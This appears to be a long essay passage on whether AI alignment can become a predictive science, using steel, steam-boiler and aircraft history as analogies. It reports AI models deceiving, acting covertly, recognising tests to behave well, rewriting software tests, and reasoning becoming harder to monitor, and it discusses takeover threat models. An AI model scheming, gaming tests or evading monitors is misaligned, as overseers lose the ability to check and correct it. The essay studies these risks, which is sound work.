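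Researchers used old theory to choose what to measure, got a surprising result, and developed new theory to explain it, much as happened with the transistor. Nobody knows why sharpness rises in realistic networks in the first place, although theorists can prove that it does in simple ones. The theory also only partly covers the small random batches of data and more complicated update rules used in most training. Cohen and others made the discovery on modest networks that classify small pictures, so it supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

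### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Before training a network, a researcher has to choose the step size. Training takes far too long if it is too small and breaks down if it is too large. A researcher can try twenty values on a small network and keep the best, but doing this with the largest models would take too much computation. The best value for a narrow network can't be reused on a wide one either, because with the usual way of setting up a network, it is too large.

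The reason is that a unit in a network adds up signals from all n units in the layer before it. The weights start out random, so the signals partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of n. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up in proportion to n. If the layer is made 100 times wider and each weight and each change stays the same size, the random sum grows about 10 times, but the effect of a training step grows 100 times.

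In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to compensate for this. They wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by some power of the width, for instance

step size = constant × width^c

They then asked which powers keep training from exploding or coming to nothing as the width goes to infinity. They found that every acceptable choice either keeps the network's internal features frozen or lets them develop. The choice that lets them develop is called the maximal update parameterization, or µP. If the theory is right, the best constant should be nearly the same for all wide networks. In 2022 Yang and others tested this on transformers of different widths. With the usual set-up, the best step size fell as the models got wider, but with µP it hardly changed. Developers can therefore tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

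µP is the best example so far of theory leading practice in this field, and it counts against the view that theorists can only explain what builders have already found. Still, Yang and Hu knew which outcome to aim for because working networks visibly learned features. The theory is also exact only for infinite width, and does not fully explain why the method works so well on real models.

With µP, developers learn something about a large model from small ones, as Fermi did with his small piles. But µP predicts only which settings will make training go well, so developers still have to find out what the trained model does.

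### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, and circuits, which combine features into new ones. If they knew the procedure a network follows, they could predict its behaviour in untested situations.

Experiments have produced a theory of how some small networks work. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others worked out how one network had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It turned the numbers into angles and combined the angles using sines and cosines. This finding gave theorists something definite to explain, and they have since worked on why training produces such a solution.

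Research on large models is much less advanced in 2026. Simon and colleagues write that researchers have found many striking mechanisms in these models, but that the work remains largely qualitative and depends on human judgement. For example, someone reads the texts that activate a feature and decides what they have in common. Researchers do not share a formal definition of a feature or of a mechanistic description. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activity, is located in particular parts of the network, and matters for only a few inputs. They also usually assume that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. If a network breaks one of these assumptions, researchers could miss a mechanism without knowing it.

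Some interpretability researchers still want a full explanatory theory, while others mostly want tools for particular problems. A tool might help a developer remove one bad behaviour without helping anyone predict the next. Another difficulty is that making networks easier to understand can make them less capable, as with OpenAI's sparse networks.

*AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, an informal essay, is more hopeful. It relies on a method by Collin Burns and others for finding what a language model "believes" without labelled answers. The method searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. Other properties also differ between a statement and its negation, so the pattern may not represent the model's belief. The essayist calls the method only a first step and admits not knowing whether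 the field is really turning into chemistry.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They call a third level psychology, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They hope that a theory of training will show when interpretability researchers' assumptions hold and how circuits form. By their own account, though, learning mechanics is the level furthest from a model's goals. Even a complete theory of training could fail to explain what a system will try to do, unless interpretability researchers can connect that theory to the model's goals.

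### The sceptics' case

*Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) collected interviews in which researchers were already disagreeing about this. Alex Smola called it "mission impossible" to understand such flexible mathematical functions in general. Zachary Lipton said that theory had not even caught up with the practice of 2014, while practice had moved on to models that combine web text, human feedback and specialised data in unpredictable ways. He also doubted that people had understood the older methods any better, because those methods had relied on features that experts designed by hand, and nobody had a theory of those features either.

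Max Welling thought that people might have to accept systems that reason in ways they cannot follow. He would be content if someone could certify such a system for a particular use, since he boards aeroplanes without understanding their software. But the engineers who certify that software can read its specification, and nobody has a comparable specification of what a language model should do in every situation.

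Gavranović (2024) writes in *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* that people do not understand the level between a network's arithmetic and its behaviour, and that there is no periodic table of neural network designs. He hopes to use category theory, a very general branch of mathematics, to supply a common language for that level. His framework describes how people build and train networks, which may help theorists, but they cannot yet use it to predict what a particular network will learn.

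Others in the interviews thought that the field had made more progress than its researchers admit. Andrew Gordon Wilson said that several supposed mysteries of neural networks also occur in much simpler statistical models, where people understand them. Kyunghyun Cho gave the example of vanishing gradients, in which the slopes used to train a deep network shrank to almost nothing in the early layers and kept it from learning. Researchers studied this fault in the 1990s and later largely fixed it by adding shortcuts between layers. Preetum Nakkiran pointed out that practitioners have good intuitions about what a change to a network will do, so networks can't be entirely unpredictable. That is true, but good intuitions don't amount to a theory, and organ builders had them too. Nakkiran's better argument is that Boyle's law of gases was useful long before anyone could explain it, and that scientists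 later built on it.

Simon and colleagues answer the complaint that decades of work haven't produced a theory by saying that networks that work well are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is reasonable, but someone could give the same answer after another twenty years of failure. They are more convincing when they admit that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off and argue that theories of small parts are already useful, a claim that µP supports.

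They also consider the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think people and AI systems are more likely to make the breakthroughs together, and they argue that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can understand. Pachocki, who doubts that a theory of generalisation is near without help from more powerful AI, might agree with much of this. The disagreement is about when a theory will arrive, and the results so far do not settle it. In about six years, researchers went from the first scaling laws for large language models to a theory that predicts one exponent on two small text datasets. Over the same period, companies released several generations of more capable models.

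### Predictions that would show a science has arrived

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade, and some of these would make good tests. A theorist could measure a new body of text and predict how fast the error will fall before anyone trains the models. Another could predict which update rule will work best for a new design and when it will fail. Theorists might also remove all the settings that developers now have to tune. Many theorists believe that real networks are just rough approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of limited size would refute this if nobody could get that benefit in any other way.

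These tests concern how well a system trains and performs. A science of what systems try to do would need different tests. Suppose that laboratories train 20 pairs of systems to repair software, using two recipes that lead to the same scores. In each pair, one system will rewrite the software's tests as soon as it can edit them, and the other will not. A theorist who knows only the recipes publishes a prediction of which system in each pair will do so, before anyone gives the systems access to the test files. Someone who guessed would get about 10 pairs right on average, and 18 or more only about once in 5,000 attempts.

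The theorist would have to predict better than an experienced developer, who may beat chance by assuming that a new system will act like the last one. This matters especially in cases where the new system does something its predecessor did not. Interpretability research could be tested in a similar way. One team would see only a model's weights and internal activity, another would see only the results of ordinary tests, and both would predict how the model acts in a situation neither had tried. If the first team kept winning, it would have learned something about the model that the model's past behaviour did not reveal.

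Researchers could run such contests now, on existing models that are safe enough to study. They would have to publish their failures too, and say beforehand where they expect their theory to break down, which Simon and colleagues also ask of learning mechanics. A good record on present models would be the first real evidence of a science of what AI systems try to do, but it would not show whether the theory holds for much more capable ones.

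## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

A good record on present models helps people build stronger ones only if it carries over to them. The English inventor Henry Bessemer had a good record when he announced in August 1856 a new way of making steel. He blew air through molten pig iron, and the oxygen burned off the carbon and silicon, which kept the metal liquid without other fuel. Within weeks several ironmasters had paid him for licences, but in their own ironworks the metal came out brittle.

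Bessemer had happened to experiment on pig iron from Blaenavon in Wales, which contained little phosphorus. Most British iron contained much more, and a few tenths of one per cent can make steel crack when it is cold. His process removed the carbon but left the phosphorus in. After chemists analysed the iron and found the cause, Bessemer switched to low-phosphorus iron. Nobody found a way to remove the phosphorus until the late 1870s, when Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, who had studied chemistry, and his cousin Percy Gilchrist did it by lining the vessel with a material rich in lime.

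Bessemer would have learned nothing about phosphorus from another hundred successful trials with Blaenavon iron, because his process depended on iron that was low in phosphorus, and Blaenavon iron always was. His licensees, who used other iron, noticed the fault at once and lost only money. Some researchers think that the results of all present experiments on AI also depend on a shared condition, and that people may not notice in time when it no longer holds.

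### Options a system has never had

The condition these researchers mention most is that present systems have no real chance of seizing power. Soares's mock dictator behaves well while the town can still remove him, but may behave differently once he commands an army. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares likewise thinks that an AI that can develop technology by itself, and could use it to overpower everyone else, would be in a fundamentally different situation from any it had met in training. One lesson he draws is to ask as little as possible of such a system. Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, so a theory with unknown faults may still be good enough for a modest task.

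The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts that nobody can safely run the most important test, giving a superintelligence a real chance to take over and seeing what it does. But people often predict what will happen in cases they have not tested. For example, he can be confident that Bob would not stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. Anyone who thinks the evidence from weaker systems is worthless therefore has to explain why a chance to take over would change how a system behaves.

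The knife example is weaker than it looks, because Carlsmith also knows what people in general do with knives, and no AI system has yet had a real chance to take over. But his demand for an explanation is fair, and he discusses a good one himself. A system that can tell when people are testing it might behave well in tests for that reason alone. Carlsmith thinks experiments can help with this too. He also points out that an AI able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts would be much weaker than a superintelligence, and might have no chance to take over. If people could hand much of the remaining work to such a system, the lessons from present models would not have to carry over as far.

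### Failures that stay hidden

Repairing problems as they appear can also fail even when the system's options stay the same. Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his screen. They can fix the errors, or they can make the software fail without a message. If they hide the errors, customers still have the faults, but the executive has lost his way of finding them. Wentworth thinks training an AI on people's ratings has the same effect, because it rewards any mistake that raters regularly overlook as well as real improvements. This can happen even with a weak system that has no plan to deceive anyone.

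People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works. The user doesn't think to ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb, and running the generator gives them no reason to.

Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and did its damage over decades of use. He says nobody could have seen the problem by testing the fuel in a laboratory. But the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that the poisoning would come on so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Doctors already knew about lead poisoning from factories, and what they had learned there also held for petrol, but people failed to act on it.

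The most general difficulty in the essay comes from Paul Christiano. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see which work. But trial and error alone will not show whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. In most engineering, people know what they want and can recognise it when they have it, whereas Wentworth thinks working out what we want and how to recognise it is a central part of alignment.

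Carlsmith does not think that trying fixes until a test shows no problem always hides the problem. It matters whether developers train the system on the test or only use the test to check the result. Even if they only check, how much a passing result shows depends on how many of the candidate fixes are real. As an invented example, suppose developers have 100 candidate fixes and a test that passes every real fix but also 10% of the failures. If 50 of the fixes are real, about 55 pass, and 91% of those are real. If only one is real, about 11 pass, and 10 of those are failures.

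Developers could work out which case they are in from the share of candidates that pass, but only if they knew how often the test misses a failure. A theory that suggested better candidates would make the same test much more informative. If developers also train on the test, the 10% figure no longer applies, because training favours failures the test misses.

### Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

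Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *More Was Possible* (2025). She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal", because each system would be similar enough to the last that work on one would help with the next. She notes that progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, and that overtly hostile behaviour like Sydney's had become vanishingly rare in ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users. She agrees that techniques from 2023 may not work on far more capable systems, but objects that the book barely argues for the radical break between present AI and superintelligence that its case depends on.

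Her point about scaling laws has little relevance here, because those laws predict only average error. ChatGPT's good behaviour is more relevant, but nearly all of it occurred in situations where the system had little to gain by behaving badly.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) with the case of an asteroid detected so late that people have only one chance to deflect it, even though they already have spacecraft and much relevant knowledge. Present alignment work could likewise be useful but not enough. If a weaker AI tried to take over and failed, people would learn something, but they still would not have experience with a system strong enough to succeed.

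In the discussion that followed, Collier withdrew some of her wording about an intelligence explosion, but not her claim that the book's argument depends on a break between weaker and stronger systems. She also objected that Harms had defined the problem as a superintelligence able to take over the world. She argued that a misaligned superintelligence might lack that ability, because taking over may require biological experiments that are slow however clever the planner is, and because success would depend on how people respond, including those working with other AIs. She expects a wide range of systems that exceed human experts but could not defeat humanity alone.

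If that range exists, people could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones than any they have now. But Harms raises the possibility that a system that cannot take over may not scheme to do so, because scheming would not get it anything it wants. The first dangerous system might then also be the first to scheme seriously. Harms considers this a hard call, and thinks the first dangerous system could also closely resemble its predecessors. So a wide range gives people more than one useful try only if they can detect bad goals in systems that would still fail to take over.

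The other participants disagreed about what to conclude from past failures. One cited a case from the book in which chatbots that companies had trained to refuse certain requests in English did not reliably refuse them in another language. The commenter took a string of such surprises as a sign that alignment is hard. Collier answered that companies had fixed most known failures once they tried, and that many of the rest came from commercial priorities. She thought the claim that alignment is technically hard has to rest on the much higher standard that future systems will require. Another participant did not object to gradual methods themselves, but complained that people use them as a reason not to face the engineering difficulties at all.

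### A guess at the odds

Harms is less certain of failure than his defence of the book might suggest. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he imagines a human-level AI that accepts correction in situations like its training, and a very careful team that tries to improve it step by step. He guesses that a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of ruining the attempt, deception or hidden problems 50%, and the team's own confusion about what it wants 70%. The chance of escaping all three is then

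0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

This calculation treats the dangers as independent. If they tended to occur together, the chance of avoiding them all would be higher, but at most 30%. Harms offers the numbers as thinking out loud. He considers it reckless to try to build a superintelligence this way, and argues only that nobody knows the attempt would fail.

Wentworth argued that training puts pressure on what a system outputs, but not directly on how it thinks. Harms answered that people can learn what an agent wants by watching it. For example, to find out whether a beaver builds dams to stop the sound of running water, they can play that sound through a loudspeaker and see whether the beaver builds over it. Harms himself raised the objection that a beaver does not know it is in an experiment.

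Wentworth then objected more broadly that people who measure something easy as evidence of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, so the measurement may not even move them in the right direction. He thinks fields without reliable feedback mostly stall or fake their progress. His objection is too strong as a general rule, since Fermi's group did learn about a large pile from small ones, though they had a theory that connected the two.

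### Whether training follows rules people can learn

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. If so, even someone who understood one system perfectly could infer little about the next. There is some evidence that networks are more regular than this. In 2018 Felix Draxler and others took networks from separate training runs and found low-error paths between their weights, so the runs had not ended in isolated solutions. In 2022 Luca Moschella and others found that separately trained networks often arrange their internal representations in similar ways. After describing each item by its similarity to a few reference items, they could connect part of one network to part of another without further training.

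These results make it more likely that there are lessons to learn, but they do not show that people have learned the right ones. Phosphorus regularly made steel brittle even when steelmakers did not know it was the cause. Andrew Ilyas and others found in 2019 that image classifiers often rely on regular patterns that help to predict the right label but that people do not notice.

Pachocki describes how lessons can stop holding in current alignment training. Developers reward behaviour that follows written principles, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. They also build on the better examples of conduct that a model has learned from human text. Training the model hard on difficult objectives can weaken that influence, because the model may learn to use reasoning that sounds well-meaning to serve the objective. So a lesson about models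 trained mostly on text may fail for models trained mostly on rewards, even if each kind behaves predictably and the change between them is gradual.

### Systems that recognise a test

Some of the best evidence on transfer comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how they trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Different researchers had built the evaluations with different methods so that they would not resemble the training.

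| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini, covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Conversations typical of ChatGPT use, deception | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The roughly thirtyfold drop in covert actions is good evidence that training in some situations can change behaviour in others. But deception in the typical conversations fell only by a factor of about 2.2. OpenAI warns against comparing the two figures directly, because it measured them differently, and says it does not fully understand why the second drop was smaller.

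One possible reason is that the models often recognised the evaluations as tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. The models also recognised tests more often after the training against deception, and after ordinary training to improve their abilities.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test. Then

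measured rate = rate when it does not recognise a test × share of tests it does not recognise

If o3 acts covertly 20% of the time when it does not suspect a test, never does so when it recognises one, and fails to recognise 65% of the tests, its measured rate of covert action is 13%. If training only improved its recognition, so that it now misses 2% of the tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.4% even though o3 was no less inclined to act covertly when it suspected nothing. The 13% and 0.4% are o3's real measured rates before and after training, but the other figures are invented. OpenAI thinks that recognition could explain some of the drop, and nothing it reports suggests that recognition improved this much, but the measured rates alone cannot rule that out.

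The experiment therefore supports transfer between situations for two models from 2025, although an unknown part of the gain came from the testing itself. It did not test transfer to more capable models. OpenAI expects those models to recognise tests more often if training methods stay the same, so a result of 0.4% on a later model could be weaker evidence than it was on o3.

### Reading a model's reasoning

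OpenAI's experiment also relied on researchers being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning. This method of checking shows the clearest decline between generations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI still called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might change.

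By September, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* (2026). Besides models' growing ability to work without written reasoning, Pachocki gives two causes. The first is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at changing it.

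OpenAI found the weakness mostly in adversarial tests, where it told the model to avoid monitoring, and saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It also found that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So Astra seems to behave better than the older model, but people are less able to check whether it does. The findings show that a method of oversight can become much less useful within a year. They don't establish whether Astra would avoid monitoring without being told to.

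Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over depends partly on what developers choose to build. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which can run a calculation through the same layers several times before writing the next word. Several safety experts were alarmed. Even if the design had not made Astra itself harder to monitor, they feared that other companies would copy it and go further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

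Bessemer kept his process working for twenty years by buying only iron that suited it. AI developers could similarly build only systems whose reasoning people can read. They would know less about other designs, but their lessons would remain valid for the systems they build. Pachocki also hopes to repair the method of reading a system's reasoning, partly by combining it with monitoring of the network's internal activity.

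### Ten known failures

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether alignment can keep up with AI progress if models help with the research, and what to do once models are smarter than people. A study it published that August is encouraging mainly on the first question. Anthropic had AI agents work as researchers and try to train ten common failures out of other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to bypass safety training. The agents tried methods, tested the results and built on what they found.

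Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten problems, and that these improved benchmark scores without making the models less capable. It measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the researchers' method.

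Anthropic also tested the best methods on benchmarks that the agents had not seen and on Petri, a program that simulates long adversarial conversations. The methods worked on both, so the agents had probably not just learned to satisfy particular tests. Carlsmith asks for this separation between training and checking. The methods also worked on larger models, 4.5 times the size according to the full report and up to 4.7 times according to the summary. This result is the most direct evidence so far that an alignment method developed on one model can work on a stronger one.

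The step from Anthropic's smaller models to its larger ones was still much smaller than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which increased the number of parameters about 117-fold. Anthropic also chose the ten failures beforehand and had benchmarks for each, so the study does not address Wentworth's worry about problems that nobody thinks to measure. None of the models had a real chance to gain power. However, the agents' success suggests that a lot of quick trial and error works well for failures people can measure, even without a theory.

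### Results that would move each side

Developers could test whether a fix transfers to much larger models by freezing it and applying it unchanged. Three steps of 4.5 times each would cover a 91-fold increase in size, and the models should also differ in design and training method. Outsiders would write the tests after the fix was final and look for failures that its inventors had not considered. If fixes kept closing most of the gap across several such changes, people who expect them to stop transferring would have to explain why the next change should be different. If fixes worked less well as the changes added up, or kept working on the old failures while serious new ones appeared, Collier's case would be much weaker.

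A second kind of experiment would test Soares's worry more directly. Researchers would give systems real options of increasing value, such as control over small but growing sums of money, while keeping each option limited enough that people could undo any harm. They would also have to show that the systems did not recognise these as tests. If a system behaved the same at every level, that would support Carlsmith's view that people can predict how systems will behave in cases they cannot test. If it began to misbehave once an option was valuable enough, even at a few hundred dollars, that would support Soares.

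Wentworth would probably not accept either result without evidence that the measurements mean what people think they mean. To provide it, one team could train faults and unwanted goals into some models and leave others alone, and a second team could try to tell them apart without knowing how many had been altered. Repeating this on each new generation would show how often the second team's methods miss a fault, which the example of the 100 fixes leaves out. If the share of missed faults stayed low as models became more capable, Wentworth would have less reason to think that people are fooling themselves. If it rose with each generation, a test that found no faults in the newest model would deserve less trust than the same result on the one before, and Collier would have reason to doubt that people will notice when an attempt has failed.

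## What the experimental phase costs and whether the cost can be limited

When people learn from failures, they or others suffer the consequences. Officials and historians have counted the deaths from high-pressure steam boilers, a technology developed by trial and error.

### Exploding steamboats

James Watt's engines ran on steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt campaigned against it because he expected boilers to explode. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, recounts what followed in her early 1990s essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). After Watt's patent expired in 1800, inventors in Britain and America soon built high-pressure engines, and Americans put them on riverboats. The Commissioner of Patents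 estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a historian's higher estimate of 3,270 deaths.

Engineers tried to make boilers safer with safety valves, which let steam out when the pressure got too high, and fusible plugs, which were pieces of metal that melted when the boiler got too hot. But the number of explosions kept rising. Operators had a reason to override the devices, since they could get more work out of the engine that way. The engineers also only partly understood the dangers, because they did not know what went on inside a boiler.

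Low water in the boilers was one cause of explosions. Boatmen knew from experience that the two went together, but Langlois and colleagues write that the boatmen did not know why. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the boat's main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Shortly before 1852, many boats got a new kind of pump that kept working at the dock.

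### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1827 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applying science to the mechanical trades, offered a medal for a way to make boilers safer, but nobody won it. In 1830 it set up a committee on explosions, which at first planned only to send out questionnaires because it had no money for experiments. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the Treasury Secretary came to offer the money. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed perhaps sixty people, Congress asked him to look into the problem, but steamboat owners refused to talk to his investigators. When he read about the institute's committee in a newspaper, he offered to pay for experiments, which the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache estimated would cost about $1,500.

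Bache's team built a small glass boiler, to watch the water, and a larger one of iron. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. Many engineers had believed that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. The team also disproved others' belief that steam broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. In an abandoned quarry, they found that boilers exploded just as violently when the pressure rose slowly, although boatmen in the West believed that only a sudden rise could burst one.

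They also found that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy in the fusible plugs, so that the plugs no longer worked as intended. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube that let heat through but protected it from the pressure.

Any of this would have been hard to learn from wrecks. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten listed 1,046 explosions known to him by 1866, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of the explosions. He complained that newspapers reported the damage at length but usually left out the boiler's size and working pressure. In 1866, a jury in Leicester blamed an explosion on decomposed steam, thirty years after the institute had reported its results to Congress.

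In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia could not say why boilers exploded, but it recommended a second, locked safety valve and a test of every boiler, much as gunsmiths tested barrels. A parliamentary committee in London made similar proposals that year. Congress required both measures in 1852. At least for these two rules, the deaths from explosions in between did more to change politicians' minds than to show engineers what to do.

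### What reduced the deaths

Congress first acted in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The new law required inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should check, and their only income was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. The much stricter law of 1852 limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising it to one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors could also order repairs and license engineers, and the government paid them.

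In the usual account, steamboats became ever more dangerous until Congress stepped in. Langlois and colleagues dispute this using estimates of how far people travelled on the western rivers. Their rates and distances give these totals, where a person-mile is one person travelling one mile:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
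| 1825–1829 | 17 | 88 | 0.45 | 196 |
| 1847–1851 | 68 | 817 | 7.8 | 105 |
| 1856–1860 | 25 | 402 | 13.7 | 29 |

Trial and error made each journey safer before 1852, as craftsmen gradually improved pumps, gauges and boilers. But people travelled 17 times as far, and deaths rose ninefold.

Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the 1838 law and a clear effect of the 1852 one. Their estimates imply that there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, but there were 47. A supporter of the 1852 law boasted in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the law's first seven months. That fits the drop in deaths from about 240 in 1852 to ten in 1853. However, 114 people died in 1854, so the 1853 figure alone is weak evidence that the law worked.

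They also suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules. Only 500 copies of the institute's report had been printed, but in 1849 10,000 copies of a new report spread its findings. That explanation is possible, but their statistics better support the law as the cause, because they found no significant break in 1850, soon after the new report, and a strong one after the law.

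The law did not cover factory and locomotive boilers, which continued to explode. In 1905, according to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, which by then enforced high standards, and 383 in the United States. One of the American explosions destroyed a shoe factory in Massachusetts and killed 58 people. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, traces the American boiler code of 1914 to that disaster. By about 1970 explosions in the United States had almost ceased, even though engineers were using far higher pressures than in Watt's day. It had taken about 150 years to make high-pressure steam safe.

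Leveson calls trial and error a very slow way to gather engineering knowledge, and says that engineers start looking early on for ways to calculate. In a later paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she adds that new technology now reaches the market in two or three years rather than thirty, and that a single accident can do much more harm. She therefore wants more effort to go into preventing the first accident.

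### Accidents that tests miss

People can prevent the first accident only if they can foresee it, and the sociologist John Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that some accidents cannot be foreseen. His example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant was swept out and died.

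Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. Its engineers had driven two 15-inch blades into a pressurised fuselage, and the hole stayed below the 40 inches the design allowed. They had also pressurised a section 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in the aircraft's life, without causing major cracks.

But that section was new and stood in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in salty Hawaiian air. Its metal sheets were badly glued, so salt water had seeped between them. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

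Downer calls this an epistemic accident, an accident that happens because engineers held a false belief for good reasons. He thinks better testing cannot rule such accidents out, because every test leaves out part of the real world, and engineers decide what to leave out using the same beliefs they are testing. Testing a corroded, badly glued fuselage might have revealed the fault, but the engineers had no particular reason to do so.

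Epistemic accidents are more likely in new kinds of design, and they tend to recur until someone finds the cause. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up within four months, the second after investigators had failed to work out what caused the first crash. Engineers also learn a great deal from such accidents. Downer thinks aircraft makers change their designs slowly partly because the lessons of old crashes may not apply to a new design.

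Downer does not claim that most accidents are epistemic. Watt foresaw exploding boilers, and OceanGate's director of marine operations foresaw the danger to the *Titan*. Downer also admits that he has no simple rule for telling an epistemic accident from a careless one, so a company could use his idea as an excuse for carelessness. The official investigators of the Aloha accident blamed the airline's maintenance.

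Downer's argument is awkward for both sides of the dispute about AI. Boeing's engineers had a theory of metal fatigue and still needed an accident to learn where that theory failed, so a theory of AI would probably not remove the need for experience. But AI developers change their designs much faster than aircraft makers do. If Downer is right, they should expect more accidents of this kind and lessons that stay useful for less time.

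### When a failure is final

After the Aloha accident, engineers could change how airlines inspected every other 737. Suppose that each trial of some technology has a 1% chance of failing. If people can recover, 100 trials cost them about one failure on average, and they learn from it. If a failure ends everything, their chance of getting through all 100 trials is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Now suppose they also learn enough from each successful trial to cut the risk of the next one by a tenth. The risks are then 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. Their sum never exceeds 10%, however long the series, so the chance of survival stays above 90%.

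With AI, though, the next trial usually involves a more capable system, which may be more dangerous:

next risk = present risk × (1 − share removed by learning) × (1 + share added by capability)

| Learning removes | Capability adds | Chance of surviving 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 37% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 12% | 22% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. People who trust small steps expect learning to lower the risk faster than growing capability raises it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite, and would put the risk of building a superintelligence far above 1% to begin with. On the rivers before 1852, learning made each mile safer, but growing traffic more than cancelled the gain. Use of the boats grew, rather than the danger of each one, but people had no better control over that growth.

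Getting through 100 trials without a disaster would not show whether the chance of doing so had been 37% or 90%. It would favour the safer case by only about 2.5 to 1. The survivors would have to learn from smaller failures instead, and those help only if they have the same causes as a disaster would. The calculation also assumes that people finish learning from one trial before they start the next.

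### Asilomar

Before any accident had happened, biologists tried to limit the harm their experiments could do. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments.

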